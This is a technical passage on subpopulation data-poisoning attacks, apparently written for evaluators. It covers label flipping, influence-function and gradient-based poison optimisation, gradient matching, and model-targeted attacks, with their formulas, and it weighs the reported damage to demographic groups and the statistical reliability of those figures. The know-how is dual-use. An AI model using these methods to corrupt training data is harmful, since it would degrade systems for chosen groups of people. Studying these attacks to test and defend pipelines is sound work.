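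More poison did not always do more harm. On annotated groups in UCI Adult, the worst accuracy loss fell from 46.7 percentage points at α = 1 to 25.0 at α = 2. Each figure is the maximum over all groups, so the group that lost 46.7 points at α = 1 lost at most 25.0 with twice as much poison. The workshop paper, which tried six poisoning rates, contains a larger reversal. At α = 5/3, an attack with 78 poison points lowered accuracy on a cluster of 47 people by 92.3 percentage points. At α = 2, which means 94 poison points for that cluster, no cluster lost more than 66.7 percentage points, so adding 16 poison points reduced the damage to that cluster by at least 25 percentage points.

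Reusing examples could explain why the second half of the poison adds little, but not why damage falls. Random variation is a more likely cause, both in training and in which few people end up in the test group. Jagielski and colleagues averaged each result over three training runs, which isn't many for a network this small.

These results date from 2020 and 2021, and even the largest model, VGG-16, is far smaller than today's language models, which commonly have billions of parameters. The 2024 experiments by Gupta and colleagues didn't use larger models either, since their largest text model, DistilBERT, is a compressed version of BERT. The damage figures are best read as evidence that the attack can work, and as a poor guide to how much damage a current system would suffer.

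### Which people the attacks harmed

The model's accuracy on Black women with a high-school education in UCI Adult fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, so it went from misclassifying about one in twelve of them to nearly one in four.

In UTKFace, the easiest annotated group to attack was people aged 60 and over in the category that covers Latino and Middle Eastern faces. The classifier's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 60%, while its accuracy on white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. Jagielski and colleagues find it notable that the attack worked at all, because the classifier receives only pixels and is trained to predict gender. They take this as a sign that the network had also learned something about race and age, which fits earlier privacy research on what networks learn unintentionally.

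In the workshop paper, five of the six most damaged annotated groups were white men with little education, whom the poisoned model predicted to earn more than they did. The sixth was highly educated white women, whom it predicted to earn less. Label flipping always pushes predictions away from a group's usual label, so predicted earnings can only rise for a low-earning group and fall for a high-earning one. The direction of the errors is therefore not evidence of the bias that Jagielski, Hand and Oprea see in the data, towards white men and against women. It may mean something that these particular groups were damaged most, but six groups are too few to support a firm conclusion.

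An attacker can also harm a demographic group without choosing one. ClusterMatch can select people by age, race and gender even when nobody supplies those labels, as the clusters of older white men and older white women show.

### How far to trust the worst-group figures

The most quotable numbers in this literature are the least reliable, because they come from small groups picked after the results were in.

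An accuracy measured on N test examples has a standard error of about

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where p is the accuracy. The same formula works for target damage if poisoning fixes none of the model's earlier mistakes in the group, and the error is larger if it fixes some. Take the worst UTKFace cluster at α = 2, with damage of 55.6%. The table in the paper gives its size as about 40 of the 7,000 training photographs, which suggests about 35 of the 6,054 test photographs. The standard error is then 8.4 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 39% to 72%. The attack clearly did something, but it could have broken well under half of the group or nearly three-quarters of it.

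The real test group may be even smaller. The worst-cluster figures for UTKFace are 22.2%, 22.2% and 55.6%, or two, two and five ninths. They would fit a group of nine test photographs, but also one of 18 or 36. The evidence is better for the workshop paper, where one cluster's accuracy fell from 82.35% to 39.22%. Those figures match 14 out of 17 before the attack and 20 out of 51 over three runs after it, so the test group almost certainly had 17 people, each worth about six percentage points. (The paper's text gives the starting accuracy as 100%, but its table gives 82.35%.) Training the model three times reduces the noise from training but doesn't add any test examples.

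With groups this small, the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small tests and found that, even with 100 questions, supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right, the interval has zero width, even when the test has only ten photographs. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula available in standard software, or a simple Bayesian interval. For a score of 100% on ten photographs, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. The paper is about evaluating language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any test scored right or wrong.

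Picking the worst group exaggerates the damage further, because that group ranks worst partly by chance. Suppose someone trains a model twice on clean data and compares the two versions on 100 groups with 35 test examples each. If each version correctly classifies 5% of inputs that the other gets wrong, the worst group will appear to have lost about 13 points of accuracy, and the worst five about 11 on average. Averaging each group's results over three such comparisons would reduce these figures to about 8 and 6. The 9.4-point loss for UTKFace at α = 0.5 could therefore be largely chance, but the 48-point loss for CIFAR-10 at α = 2 could not.

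Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem in fairness testing. They simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups. All the common summaries of how much accuracy varies between groups, including the gap between best and worst, overstated the true differences, and did so more as the number of groups grew. Resampling the test data to get an error bar (the bootstrap) did not help by itself. When every group had the same true accuracy, the ordinary bootstrap interval for the variance between groups missed the true value in all 1,000 repetitions. They also note that some race-and-gender groups in UCI Adult have fewer than 50 people.

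Jagielski and colleagues report the undefended attack on UTKFace clusters a second time, as a baseline for testing defences, which allows a rough check of their results. The worst cluster lost 16, 26 and 48 points in the baseline, compared with 22.2, 22.2 and 55.6 in the main results. Averages over the ten worst clusters agree better, at about 8, 14 and 25 points compared with 7.3, 12.8 and 29.4. But even these averages are a poor guide to the damage in a typical group. The ten UTKFace groups mentioned earlier, on which the last-layer model lost 12.2 points at α = 2, lost far fewer points than the ten worst.

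Selection also affects the comparison between clusters and annotated groups. On UTKFace, the five worst clusters come from 100 candidates and the five worst annotated groups from at most 20, so the clusters had more chances to produce an extreme result. The workshop paper's comparison is fairer because it has 31 clusters and 35 annotated groups. At α = 1, its six worst clusters lost 42.7 points on average and its six worst annotated groups lost 16.9, so the advantage of clusters looks real.

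The group sizes in the main tables are averages over the three poisoning rates. Fractional values such as 40.3 suggest that the worst-affected group changed with the rate, so the columns of the table above don't show what happens to one group as poison increases. Readers also can't calculate the number of poison points from the average sizes. For the worst CIFAR-10 cluster at α = 0.5, the text gives 158 poison points, which implies a group of 316 images, but the listed average is 126.8.

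Gupta and colleagues give another reason to be wary of very large losses reported for tiny groups. They found that the smallest annotated groups in CivilComments and CelebA lost only 4 and 9 points on average, even at high poisoning rates, and they consider attacks on such groups infeasible. Clusters may be easier targets, so these findings don't refute the earlier results, but they are what we would expect if selection had inflated some of those results.

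Even with an interval, an attack's success rate doesn't show how much damage the attack did unless the group's accuracy before the attack is also reported. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 "truck" labels to "car", 0.5% of the training set, made a vehicle classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars, with a 95% interval of 88.4% to 100%. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were about 3% of the data, so misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by almost 3 points, unless the clean model already got most trucks wrong or the poisoned model did better on other vehicles. The clean model's accuracy on trucks would show which explanation is right.

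An evaluator can avoid most of these problems with a few habits:

- Choose the worst groups on one half of the test data and measure the damage on the other half.
- Compare two models trained on clean data in exactly the same way, and report their worst-five difference next to the poisoned one.
- Follow the same groups across all values of α, with collateral damage at each.
- Give the number of test examples in every group, a Wilson interval for its accuracy before and after, and the damage to all groups tested as well as the worst.

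## Strengthening the poison with influence functions and gradients

Label flipping leaves the inputs unchanged, but with images the attacker can also adjust the pixels, using gradients to find the most damaging changes. A pipeline that withstands flipped labels may still fail against these methods, so evaluators need to know about them. It also helps to know which ones are too slow or unreliable to be worth running on a large network.

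### A problem inside a problem

Suppose the attacker has a set A of group members from the auxiliary dataset, with their true labels. Let L_A(θ) be the average loss on A for a model with parameters θ, and let z stand for an input together with its label. The attacker wants the poison points D_p that solve

$$\max_{D_p}\;L_A\big(\theta(D_p)\big),\qquad \theta(D_p)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n+m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(z^p_j,\theta)\right)$$

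The expression on the right is ordinary training on n clean points and m poison points. The one on the left is the attacker's search for poison points that make the trained model perform badly on the group. The formula doesn't limit collateral damage, so Jagielski and colleagues rely on the choice of group to limit it.

An attacker can't strengthen the poison by trial and error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so 120 poison images give the attacker nearly 370,000 numbers to choose, and testing any one choice means training a model. Gradients would narrow the search, but computing them means tracing each pixel's effect through every training step. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, call direct optimisation intractable for deep networks for this reason. They calculate that MetaPoison, an earlier attack that traced gradients through only two training steps at a time,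 took about as much computation as 8,900 epochs of normal training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, note that the most direct way of tracing a whole run would need terabytes of storage even for a toy model of handwritten digits.

Practical attacks therefore replace the inner problem with something cheaper.

### Estimating the effect of a poison point without retraining

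Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Start with a model trained on clean data alone, whose parameters θ̂ minimise the average training loss R(θ). Now add one poison point z with a small weight ε. (A full extra example has a weight of about 1/n.) The minimum shifts by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient of the combined loss is zero:

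$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)=0$$

Close to θ̂, the training loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, so a quadratic can stand in for it. The gradient of a quadratic changes in proportion to the distance moved, which gives ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. The poison point's own gradient hardly changes over such a small shift, so what remains is

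$$H\Delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter. It measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the shift in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way would worsen the fit to the clean data, and enlarges the shift where the loss is nearly flat.

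The change in the group's loss is the shift Δ multiplied by the gradient of L_A:

$$\text{change in }L_A\approx-\varepsilon\,\nabla L_A(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence of z on the group. To make a poison point with input x and label y more harmful, the attacker works out how its influence changes with each pixel:

$$\text{direction in which to move }x:\quad-\nabla_\theta L_A^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y,\hat\theta)$$

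The last factor measures how a small change to each pixel would alter the point's gradient. The attack moves the pixels slightly in this direction, brings any out-of-range values back into range, and repeats. Koh and Liang also retrained the model after each round.

They trained only the top layer of a network to classify images as dogs or fish, using 1,800 images, and attacked the test images one at a time. Changing one training image, by too little for a person to notice, flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Changing ten training images flipped all but one. In a test closer to attacking a group, one altered training image made the model misclassify 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog, though the attack had used those same 30 photographs.

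Subpopulation poisoning is a harder case for the approximation than these experiments were, because it adds dozens of points that all shift the model in the same direction. Koh and Liang wrote that their method depends on the model not changing too much, and they left the effect of a whole subpopulation of training examples as an open question. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, confirmed that the estimate can be inaccurate for groups of examples and added a correction term that improved it for linear models.

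Working with the Hessian H requires the most computation. H has 64 million entries for the 8,000 parameters of a VGG-16's last layer, and would have about 18 quadrillion for all 134 million parameters. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹∇L_A without writing H out. They use many products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. This makes the method possible for networks of moderate size, but it's still slow.

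### Replacing training with a single step

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, which they call gradient optimisation. It assumes that the poisoned model is one gradient step away from a clean one:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\frac{\eta}{n+m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i,\theta_{\text{old}})+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\ell(z^p_j,\theta_{\text{old}})\right)$$

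For a small step, the change in the group's loss is ∇L_A multiplied by θ_new − θ_old. The sum over clean points doesn't depend on the poison, so the attacker can ignore it. The part they control is

$$-\frac{\eta}{n+m}\,\nabla L_A^\top\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z^p_j,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The derivative of L_A with respect to a poison point's input x is, up to a constant factor, −∇L_Aᵀ ∇_x∇_θ ℓ(x, y, θ_old). This is the influence direction with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, which treats the training loss as equally curved in every direction. Jagielski and colleagues start from flipped-label points and apply 50 of these updates.

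The correct sign in these formulas depends on whether A has its true labels or the attacker's. In the derivations above, A has its true labels, so the attacker wants to raise the loss on A. Jagielski and colleagues also say they want to increase the loss on their target dataset, but they give −∇L_A as the best change to the parameters, and a step in that direction lowers the loss. Their formulas make sense if the target dataset has the attacker's wrong labels, because the attacker wants a low loss on photographs of older men labelled "woman". Either convention works if used throughout, but mixing them produces poison that makes the model better on the group.

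The two conventions also produce different poison. In a task with two classes, a photograph's true-label and wrong-label gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but the gradient is larger for the label to which the model assigns the lower probability. The average true-label gradient over a group therefore mostly reflects photographs whose true label the model gives a low probability, while the average wrong-label gradient mostly reflects those whose true label it gives a high probability.

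### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters. The training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the group's loss, with true labels, has the gradient (3, 1). Then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla L_A=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}\nabla L_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\10\end{pmatrix}$$

Gradient optimisation looks for poison whose gradient points away from (3, 1), so it concentrates on the first parameter. The influence method looks for poison whose gradient points away from (0.3, 10), so it works almost entirely on the second. The two directions are about 70 degrees apart, which is enough for the methods to disagree about whether a given point does any harm:

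| Poison point | Its gradient | Predicted change in the group's loss, gradient optimisation | Predicted change, influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−1, 0.2) | +2.8 | −1.7 |
| Q | (0.2, −1) | +0.4 | +9.9 |

The predictions are per unit of step size for gradient optimisation and per unit of ε for influence, so they can be compared only within a column. P's predicted harm is seven times Q's under gradient optimisation, but the influence estimate predicts that P would help the group.

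Each method is right about a different stage of training. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the poison point's gradient g stays constant, then after k steps of gradient descent from the clean minimum, the parameter with curvature h has moved by

$$-\frac{\varepsilon g}{h}\Big(1-(1-\eta h)^k\Big)$$

For k = 1 this equals −ηεg, which does not depend on the curvature, as in gradient optimisation. As k grows it approaches −εg/h, the influence estimate. With a learning rate of 0.05, point P raises the group's loss for the first 32 steps and lowers it after that. The steep parameter moves quickly, but the clean data soon stop it, while the flat one keeps moving for hundreds of steps. Koh and Liang noticed that their dog-and-fish attack also favoured flat directions, altering training images along directions in which the data varied little.

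### What optimisation added on UTKFace

Jagielski and colleagues compared the methods on ten groups of UTKFace photographs. The table gives the average target damage in percentage points.

| Model | Method | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, last layer trained | Label flipping | 3.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| | Gradient optimisation | 4.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| | Influence | 23.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
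| VGG-16, all layers trained | Label flipping | 13.4 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| | Gradient optimisation | 13.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| | Influence | timed out | timed out | timed out |

On the last-layer model at α = 1, gradient optimisation nearly doubled the damage from flipped labels, and influence optimisation more than quadrupled it. Influence-optimised poison at α = 0.5 did almost twice the damage of flipped labels at α = 2, with a quarter as many poison points. Influence functions suit this model well because training one layer on fixed features with cross-entropy is a convex problem. The loss surface is a single bowl, so their quadratic approximation has a good chance of holding.

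Gradient optimisation took about 40 seconds per attack and the influence attack about 5.4 hours, nearly 500 times as long. But the influence attack ran for 250 iterations and gradient optimisation for 50, so some of the gap in damage may come from the extra iterations. This would have been easy to check, because 250 iterations of gradient optimisation would have taken under four minutes at the reported speed.

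When training adjusted every layer, gradient optimisation made the poison less effective than plain label flipping at all three rates, reducing the damage by over 13 points at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues stopped the influence attack because it hadn't finished its first iteration after five minutes, and they estimated that a full attack would take more than a day. They conclude that both methods "break down at larger model sizes". For influence, though, the experiment shows only that the method was too slow, since they have no damage figure for it on the large model.

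The optimised poison may also be easier to spot than flipped-label poison, which consists of real photographs. Koh and Liang kept their changes too small to see, but Jagielski and colleagues required only that every pixel stay between 0 and 255, so an altered photograph may no longer look much like a face. They don't report how the altered photographs looked.

### Why influence estimates fail in deep networks

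Jagielski and colleagues explain the result on the large model by citing *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). Basu and colleagues estimated the influence of individual training examples, then removed each one, retrained the model, and compared the estimate with the actual change. They report rank correlations, where 1 means the estimates rank the examples in exactly the right order.

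The smallest experiments used Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough for an exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered the correlation and increased the largest curvature, so the quadratic approximation held over a shorter distance.

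On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50. Both figures are for the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence. The estimates were often worse for more typical images.

Several problems combine to make influence estimates unreliable for deep networks. A deep network's loss has many minima, so a retrained model may settle in a different one from the one the estimate describes. Large networks also require approximating the inverse Hessian, which adds error. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the term ∇R(θ̂), which the derivation sets to zero, isn't zero. Basu and colleagues saw the effect of this on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million photographs. Training for two extra epochs with no data removed changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily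 hide the effect of removing one photograph. The estimates' correlations with the retraining results were below 0.15, but the retraining was so noisy that even a perfect estimate might have correlated poorly.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined how influence estimates are validated and considered the reason for the fragility still unclear.

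The fragility results also support Jagielski and colleagues' explanation less strongly than they may seem to. On CIFAR-10, Basu and colleagues found correlations of about 0.6 for VGG-13 and VGG-14, close relatives of the VGG-16 on which gradient optimisation failed. Gradient optimisation ignores curvature, so its failure is little evidence about the accuracy of a proper influence estimate. Another likely cause of the failure is that gradient optimisation fits the poison to one fixed set of parameters. When every layer is training, the features change, and an adjustment that worked for the original features may do nothing for the new ones.

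### Newer estimates and influence-guided editing

Work from 2025 shows that deep networks are more predictable than older results implied. Engstrom and colleagues introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that computes exact gradients through a complete training run. It saves only a few intermediate states and recomputes the rest by repeating parts of the run, which works because the data order and all other randomness are fixed. They report that it can handle models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

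Exact gradients were often infinite or useless for optimisation under ordinary training procedures, because tiny changes to the data could alter the outcome erratically. Engstrom and colleagues therefore redesigned the training procedure to respond more smoothly. In a poisoning test, they then lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. This was an availability attack, so the result does not measure damage to a chosen group. The test also favours the attacker, since a real victim has no reason to use the smoother training procedure or reveal the order of the data.

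*MAGIC* (2025) predicts how a model would change if developers removed part of its training data. When a random 1% was removed, its predictions matched real retraining almost perfectly, while older methods scored below 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its accuracy fell when 20% was removed. The method might let an evaluator predict the damage from subpopulation poison without retraining, since such poison often makes up less than 1% of a training set. However, its accuracy may fall at a smaller fraction for poison than for random data, because poison is concentrated on one group, while a random 1% has little effect on any one group.

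Curvature may matter less for some purposes than the two-parameter example suggests. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple first-order approximations matched or outperformed standard influence functions at finding the training data behind a model's unwanted behaviour, and ran over 20 times faster. However, a method can rank existing examples well without being precise enough to design new ones. Even ranking remains unreliable when the data are poisoned. *Delta-Influence* reports that two leading estimators, EK-FAC and TRAK, often fail to trace a poisoned model's behaviour to the responsible examples.

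*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest recent relative of the influence attack, a method that makes small edits to existing training examples rather than adding new ones. Rosser and colleagues report that editing 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data could be as effective as inserting explicit poison, and that the effect carried over between architectures. This is evidence that influence-guided poisoning can work on neural networks. But the aim was to match explicit poison, so the result doesn't show that optimisation works better than simply adding bad examples.

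Language models are harder to poison this way. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that *Infusion* changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and that its effects on transformers and language models shrank with longer training. It also cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models only weakly matched the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data. Its experiments instead use influence only to choose which fine-tuning examples to change, then rewrite the whole response in each.

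### Gradient matching

Witches' Brew attacks deep networks without estimating curvature. Geiping and colleagues start with a clean model and a target image xᵗ that they want the model to assign to a wrong class, y_adv. The attack is clean-label, so they can't simply add xᵗ to the training set with that label. They instead take training images that really belong to class y_adv and adjust the pixels until the combined gradient of these images points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled target:

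$$\min_{\text{pixel changes}}\;1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x^t,y_{\text{adv}},\theta),\;\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x^p_j,y_{\text{adv}},\theta)\Big)$$

The target gradient here uses the attacker's label. With this convention, gradient optimisation maximises the product of the same two gradients, so the methods are closely related. The cosine depends only on the gradients' directions and not on their lengths, which vary greatly during training.

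Geiping and colleagues prove that each training step also lowers the attacker's loss if the learning rate is small enough and the angle between the training gradient and the attacker's gradient stays below 90 degrees by some fixed margin. This is a strong assumption, because they optimise the poison for a single set of parameters, while the victim's model passes through thousands during training. In a test with ResNet-18, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas it became negative when the model was trained on clean data.

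The attack's success depended heavily on how the victim trained the model. Developers often crop, shift and mirror images at random during training, and when the victim did this, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 32.5%. Applying the same random changes while optimising the poison brought it back to 91%. On a separate benchmark, poison made with ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that architecture but only 8% against VGG-11. Optimising against six models of three architectures raised the VGG-11 figure to 35%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the training images altered, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a newly trained ResNet-18. Making that kind of poison took under four GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 500 GPU-days for MetaPoison.

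These are targeted attacks on known images. Jagielski and colleagues tested whether the attack works better when the targets belong to the same subpopulation. They ran it 24 times with 30 CIFAR-10 targets drawn from one cluster, and 24 times with 30 drawn at random from one class, using 500 poison images each time. On average, the attack hit 13.4% of the clustered targets (about four of 30) and 7.2% of the random ones (about two of 30), so they reported that it was 86% more effective on clustered targets. Success varied widely, and the best cluster reached 95%.

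A similar experiment used Koh and Liang's influence attack, altering a single training image to target 30 photographs of dogs. The attack also worked better on clusters. The five most successful attacks averaged 60% for clustered targets and 24% for random ones. Both experiments support the idea that a network treats members of a cluster alike, so a change affecting one tends to affect others. Neither experiment measured errors on unseen members of the cluster, so the target damage is unknown.

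### Steering towards a chosen model

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, divide the attacker's problem differently. The attacker first picks a complete set of parameters, θ_p, for a model that fails on the group. The poison then only has to steer training towards that model. The algorithm builds the poison one point at a time:

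1. Train a model θ_t on the clean data and the poison chosen so far.
2. Find the input and label for which θ_t has the highest loss compared with θ_p.
3. Add that point to the poison, and repeat until the two models are close enough.

Step 2 chooses the available point on which θ_p most outperforms the current model, so retraining on it moves the parameters towards θ_p. The attacker doesn't have to fix the number of poison points beforehand.

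For convex losses with suitable regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), Suya and colleagues prove that this converges. They measure the distance between two models by the largest amount by which the first one's loss exceeds the second's on any possible input. After T poison points, that distance is at most

$$\frac{r(T)+L(\theta_p;D_c)-L(\theta_c;D_c)}{c\,T}$$

Here L(·; D_c) is the total loss on the clean data, θ_c is the model trained on clean data alone, and c is a constant. The term r(T) comes from online learning theory and grows only like log T, so the expression shrinks towards zero. The target is easier to reach if it fits the clean data almost as well as θ_c does.

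They also prove a lower bound, and without the regularisation terms the argument is short. Training can only produce θ_p if no other model θ has a lower total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. So wherever θ fits the clean data better than θ_p, the poison has to make up the difference. One poison point can contribute at most the largest gap between the two models' losses on any single input, which means the number of poison points must satisfy

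$$|D_p|\;\ge\;\frac{L(\theta_p;D_c)-L(\theta;D_c)}{\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big]}\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ with a positive denominator}$$

Suya and colleagues attacked three clusters of low earners in the UCI Adult dataset, all of whom the clean model classified correctly. Against a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary), the attack lowered accuracy on each cluster to 0.5% or less. It used 1,866, 2,097 and 2,163 poison points. The lower bounds on the number needed to reach the same models were 1,667, 1,831 and 1,863, so at most about 14% of the poison points were unnecessary. With the same number of points, an earlier model-targeted method, the KKT attack, left accuracy at 15.4%, 6.9% and 20.3%.

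Near-optimal doesn't mean small here. The poison amounted to between 12% and 14% of the 15,682 clean training records, far more than in the label-flipping experiments. Part of the reason is the goal, since the attacker wanted every member of the cluster misclassified. The lower bound also applies only to reaching one particular model, and a different model that fails on the same group might need less poison. (Suya and colleagues chose their targets with a simple heuristic, and later work used better-chosen ones to study which groups are vulnerable.)

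The attacker in this method knows the entire training set and can add points with any features and labels, so the method tests the worst case rather than simulating a realistic outsider. The guarantees don't cover deep networks. The attack still worked well on logistic regression, but Suya and colleagues couldn't compute a valid lower bound because they couldn't reliably find the exact maximum in the denominator.

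### When label flipping is a sufficient test

If flipped labels at a realistic α already do more damage than the evaluator can accept, the pipeline is vulnerable, and testing optimised poison won't change that finding. Label flipping is also a sensible main test for text models and for neural networks trained on tabular data. Jagielski and colleagues optimised only images, because small, continuous adjustments make sense for pixels but not for words or job categories. For a linear model on tabular data, however, the model-targeted attack is practical.

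For image networks in which every layer trains, label flipping is the right attack to try first, since it did more damage than gradient optimisation and takes almost no work to prepare. If it does little damage, that is some evidence that the network resists a simple attacker, but not that it resists gradient matching or attacks that compute exact gradients through training. Both have worked on such networks, although for other goals.

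A good result against label flipping is the least reliable evidence of safety when a pipeline trains only a final layer on frozen features. On UTKFace, label flipping at α = 1 caused a loss of about 8 points, while influence-optimised poison caused a loss of nearly 39. Developers often train only the final layer, and this set-up is small enough to run the influence attack overnight, so an evaluator should run it before calling the pipeline safe.

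If careful annotators label every image, a clean-label attack such as gradient matching is a more relevant test than label flipping. The test would draw its targets from one group and measure the damage on members of that group that the attack never used.

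## Why some groups and some models are easier to poison

The same attack can make a model fail on one group but barely affect another of the same size. An evaluator who can't test every group needs to know what makes a group, or a model, vulnerable. The most extensive evidence about groups comes from *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, in which Rose, Suya and Evans attacked about 15,000 groups, one at a time.

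### Measuring difficulty on 15,000 groups

Rose and colleagues define attack difficulty as the smallest number of poison points needed to make a model misclassify at least half of a group, divided by the size of the clean training set. They had earlier required every member to be misclassified, but a few outliers often determined the result, so they lowered the threshold to half.

Nobody knows the true smallest number of poison points, so they estimated it with the model-targeted attack from the previous section. For each group, they tried target models with error rates from 50% to 100% on that group and kept the smallest poison set that worked. They also ran the older KKT attack, which never found a smaller set.

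All the victim models were linear support vector machines. Most of the data was synthetic and consisted of two clouds of points in a plane, one for each label. Rose and colleagues varied the distance between the clouds (13 values) and the share of labels assigned at random (11 values), and generated ten datasets for each combination, 1,430 in all. They split each dataset into 16 clusters and took the negative-label points in each cluster as a group. They excluded empty groups and groups in which the clean model already misclassified at least half the points, which left 12,317 groups.

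The UCI Adult experiment used one group for every combination of up to three attribute values, and each group included only people who earned 50,000 dollars or less. Of these 4,338 groups, 2,736 needed at least some poison.

When the clean model was inaccurate, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one poorly separated dataset, the hardest of the four groups that Rose and colleagues illustrate took 70 poison points against 2,000 clean ones, a difficulty of 0.035. In a well-separated dataset, difficulty across the four illustrated groups ranged from just over 0.05 to just under 0.36. When the model was accurate, groups were harder to attack on average but varied much more in difficulty, so the attacker's choice of group mattered more.

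### The loss gap

Rose and colleagues compared attack difficulty with four properties of a group: its size, the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, and what they call the model loss difference, or loss gap. Only the loss gap correlated strongly with difficulty, and it did so on both the synthetic data and UCI Adult. For a group G it is

$$\text{gap}(G)=\min_{\theta\,:\,\text{error on }G\,\ge\,50\%}\;\big[L(\theta;D_c)-L(\theta_c;D_c)\big]$$

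As before, L(·; D_c) is the total loss on the clean training data and θ_c is the clean model. Rose and colleagues couldn't search all possible target models, so they took the minimum over the ones they had generated. A small gap means that some model gets the group wrong but still fits the clean data almost as well as the clean model does, so the attacker has little correct data to outweigh.

An attack on one synthetic group needed 87 poison points to make the victim misclassify half the group when the target model had a low loss on the clean data, but 647 when the target model fitted the clean data worse. Many of the extra points went into making the victim copy behaviour of the worse target model that had nothing to do with the group.

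In two dimensions, the gap depends mostly on where a group lies, as with the two circles described above. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), an earlier interactive article by Rose, Suya and Evans, animates the attacks. Groups at the edge of a cloud were easy to attack, while one in the middle took more than 800 poison points.

For convex models, part of this correlation follows from the lower bound in the previous section, which holds for any comparison model θ, including the clean one. With the clean model as the comparison, and leaving regularisation aside, the bound implies that the number of poison points needed to produce a given model is at least that model's loss gap divided by the most a single point can contribute. If one point can contribute at most 2 units of loss, a model with a gap of 50 takes at least 25 points and a model with a gap of 500 takes at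 least 250. The experiments also show that the gap still predicts difficulty when a point's contribution varies between groups. They don't test whether it does so for a deep network, or for an attacker who can only flip labels.

### Why accuracy and descriptions are poor guides

Groups on which the clean model was less accurate were roughly easier to poison when compared across whole datasets, but within a dataset clean accuracy didn't predict much. Two synthetic groups in the same dataset had similar sizes and lay about equally far from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, yet one took twice as many poison points as the other. Accuracy and loss on a group depend on how far its members lie from the boundary, and contain no information about which other points a shifted boundary would affect.

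Two groups of women in clerical jobs in the UCI Adult census data differ only in relationship status, which is "not in family" for one and "unmarried" for the other. They make up 1.3% and 1.1% of the training data, and the clean model classifies both perfectly. The attack difficulty was 0.07 for the first group, or roughly 1,100 poison points, and 0.02 for the second, or roughly 300.

Rose and colleagues looked for an easily understood property that could explain these differences. The best candidate was the share of high earners among all people with the same attributes, which they call ambient positivity. High earners who resemble the group already push the model towards the label the attacker wants. Among selected groups of similar size, those with a higher share were easier to poison. But groups with nearly the same share, between 0.2 and 0.3, still varied widely in difficulty, so an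 evaluator can't reliably rank groups from their descriptions.

### Larger models

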